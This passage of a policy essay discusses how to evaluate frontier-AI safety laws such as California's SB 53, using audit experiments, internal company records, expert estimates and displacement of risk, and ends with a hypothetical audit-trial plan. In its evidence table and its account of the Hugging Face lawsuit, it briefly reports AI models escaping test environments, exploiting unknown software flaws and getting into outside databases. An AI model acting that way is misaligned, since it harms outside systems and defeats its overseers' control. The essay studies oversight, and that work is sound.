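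California may try something similar. In November an expert panel recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A staff member at METR had told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

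An experiment on whole companies would be too small. With six developers, there are only 20 ways to choose which three are audited. Even if all three audited developers did better than the other three, luck would produce a split that extreme, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so no result could be significant at the usual 5% level.

The agency could instead randomise within companies. If six developers run 200 AI agent projects between them, it could pick 100 of them at random for an extra audit. All 200 would still get the ordinary checks, so the agency wouldn't have to leave a dangerous project unexamined to run the experiment.

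This would measure the effect of extra audits, not of the whole regime, since the law applies to both groups. The estimate could also be too low, because a developer that learns of a problem from an audit may also fix it in its other projects, which would shrink the difference between the two groups.

### Evidence from inside the firm

An evaluator who can't find a comparison group can examine how a company made a decision. Suppose a developer adds a monitoring system to its test environment soon after a law takes effect. The evaluator would look for earlier plans to buy the same system, meeting minutes that mention the law, and signs of other motives, such as a customer's complaint.

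The value of a document depends on how likely it would be to exist under each explanation. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the law caused the purchase. If it did, there is a 60% chance of finding a memo that cites the law as the reason. If it didn't, there is still a 10% chance, because someone may have mentioned the law to win approval for a project they already wanted. After finding such a memo, the evaluator should raise the probability to:

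(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

If a thorough search finds no memo, the probability falls to about 31%. But once companies know that evaluators look for these memos, they can write one for every decision, and finding one will be very weak evidence. Records from before the evaluation are more convincing. Interviews with former employees would also help, and California's panel recommended extending whistleblower protections to them.

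Even a well-documented decision is evidence only of a change in conduct, so the evaluator still has to estimate how much harm the monitoring prevented. The evaluator may have to ask experts for ranges for the harm that would have occurred without the law, in two rounds with a discussion in between, as in the ransomware study. The evaluator can also ask them questions with known answers to find out who gives ranges that are too narrow.

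Suppose five experts estimate that a law reduced risk by 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The average is 24%, but the evaluator should publish all five numbers, because the first expert thinks the law did not reduce risk at all.

Experts who have read the same few incident reports may also share the same mistakes, and it is hard to find people who know the field and have no stake in it. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, discloses that one contributor now works at the California office that receives incident reports, another at Anthropic, and one of the advisers at OpenAI. Such people may well give the best-informed estimates, but an evaluator should check whether their answers differ from those of experts without such ties.

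### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026; lead writer Scott Singer) explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government gains some power to verify what they say. The law could therefore achieve part of its aim even before it prevented any harm, if officials learned something from it that they wouldn't otherwise have known.

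The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is an argument for the law's design, but to find out what the law has done, we need to distinguish changes in documents from changes in conduct and changes in risk.

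| | Evidence from 2026 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Large developers have to publish safety frameworks, and OpenAI wrote one to fit three states' laws | Whether the commitments became stricter |
| Conduct | Models escaped from test environments in dozens of incidents | Whether developers tested and monitored more than they would have without the law |
| Risk | Models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases | How much harm would have occurred without the law |

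The best evidence is about companies' documents. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks in 2025, before California's law took effect, and those grades can serve as a baseline. Someone could grade the current frameworks on the same criteria, although any improvement might be due as much to the European Code of Practice as to California's law.

Developers' conduct is harder to check. Before SB 53 took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law included no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

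The lawsuit against OpenAI partly supports this, because it followed an attack that the victim had made public. California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement in which the attorney general called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A court has yet to decide the allegations, and the figure of 80 can't show a trend without a count for 2025 that uses the same definition.

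The state's own figures won't help much at first. Officials will start publishing yearly summaries of incident reports in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law's bar for reporting as high, and the first summary could therefore show no incidents for a year with dozens of escapes. The expert panel wants companies to report more kinds of incident, and to report them within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Those changes would make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

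So far, SB 53 has produced documents, but there is little evidence that it changed conduct and no good estimate of its effect on risk. It has also had mixed success in producing evidence, since the public learned of the year's best-known attack from Hugging Face. The incidents don't prove that the law failed, because there might have been more without it. Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent as models improve, so a rising count in 2027 would be equally hard to interpret.

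The governor's panel recommended compulsory independent testing and safety standards set by the state, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It did so without waiting for an estimate of the original law's effect. That may be sensible given the danger, but if the changes take effect soon, nobody will be able to measure what the original law would have achieved.

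### Risk that moves elsewhere

A regime can reduce harm from the companies it covers while increasing harm from others. Suppose covered developers' models would cause 100 units of harm without a regime, and uncovered developers' models would cause another 100. The regime cuts harm from the covered models to 60, but some criminals switch to the uncovered models, and harm from those rises to 115. Total harm falls by 25, from 200 to 175.

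An evaluator who used the uncovered developers as a comparison group would get a much larger effect:

(60 − 100) − (115 − 100) = −55

Harm displaced to the comparison group makes that group look worse, so the regime seems more effective than it is. Adding up harm from both groups avoids this mistake, but the evaluator then needs another way to estimate what the total would have been without the regime.

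Strict rules on public release can also move risk inside a company, because a developer might keep a model for internal use, where fewer outsiders can see what it does. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so a count of harm from released products would not have included it. California's panel recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which would at least show whether internal use was growing.

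Harm may also move abroad if attackers turn to foreign models or developers leave. The available figures don't suggest that investors left California in the law's first year. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the American total. But about half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and investment is a poor guide to where attackers get their tools. Whether harm in other countries counts against the regime depends on whether the government's stated aims included protecting people there.

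### Rules against rare disasters

A National Academies committee studied a similar problem in industries such as pipelines and offshore oil. It concluded that rules are inherently difficult to assess when their main purpose is to prevent catastrophes that are already rare. Regulators still need a reasoned basis for their choices, and the committee thought they relied too much on generic lists of the advantages of each type of rule. It advised them to choose a design that suits the problem, the industry and their own capacity to enforce it.

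The type of rule also affects how easy it is to evaluate. American car safety rules deal separately with lighting, braking, stability and other causes of harm, so an engineer can test whether each required feature works. Frontier-AI laws mostly let the firm choose its precautions, and one developer might isolate its test environments while another hires more lawyers. An average effect across the two would not describe either, so an evaluator would need to know what each company did before judging whether the law had reduced the chance of a disaster.

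For frontier AI, it makes sense to test individual precautions experimentally and use the results to help estimate catastrophic risk. This approach can't prove that a regime prevented a disaster.

### A plan to fix before the rules apply

The hypothetical plan below tests whether extra audits are worth adding to annual audits like those that will start in Illinois in 2028. It assumes that an agency has the power to inspect developers' records.

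The agency first has to decide how large an effect would justify the cost. Suppose the extra audits would cost $30 million a year, and the projects that receive them would otherwise cause $100 million of harm. The audits break even if they reduce harm by 30%. If all incidents are about equally harmful, the agency needs to detect a 30% fall in their number. That takes about 147 expected incidents in the projects without extra audits and 103 in the others, by the method used earlier for incident counts. It takes more if one faulty project tends to cause several incidents.

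| Part of the plan | What the agency commits to |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Confirmed unauthorised actions by AI agents against outside systems or people, per million agent runs, in internal as well as public use. Severe cases also appear separately. |
| Proxies | The share of staged escapes that monitoring stops, and the share of audit findings that developers fix within 90 days |
| Baseline data | A random sample of agent runs from every month of 2027, classified by the definitions that will apply in 2028 |
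| Comparison | All projects get the annual audit. A random half also get an unannounced extra audit each year in 2028 and 2029. |
| Check for displacement | Incidents involving smaller developers and foreign models, and each large developer's internal use of compute |
| Minimum effect worth detecting | 30% fewer unauthorised actions in projects with extra audits |
| Who measures | Evaluators whom the agency selects and pays. A second team recounts a tenth of the sample without knowing which projects had extra audits. |
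| Results that would change the rules | If the 95% range rules out a fall of 30% or more, the extra audits end. If it includes such a fall and rules out no effect, every project gets them. If it includes both, the trial continues for a year. |

The agency should publish this plan before 2027, when it begins collecting the baseline data. If those data include too few incidents, the agency can lengthen the trial or include more projects, but it should do so before anyone sees the 2028 results. Auditors should immediately report dangerous faults in either group, even if fixing them makes the comparison less clear.

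If the trial's results were disappointing, the agency would end only the extra audits. Every project in the trial also gets the annual audit, so the trial can't show what would happen without it. To find that out, the agency would need internal company documents and expert estimates, which it should also start collecting in 2027.
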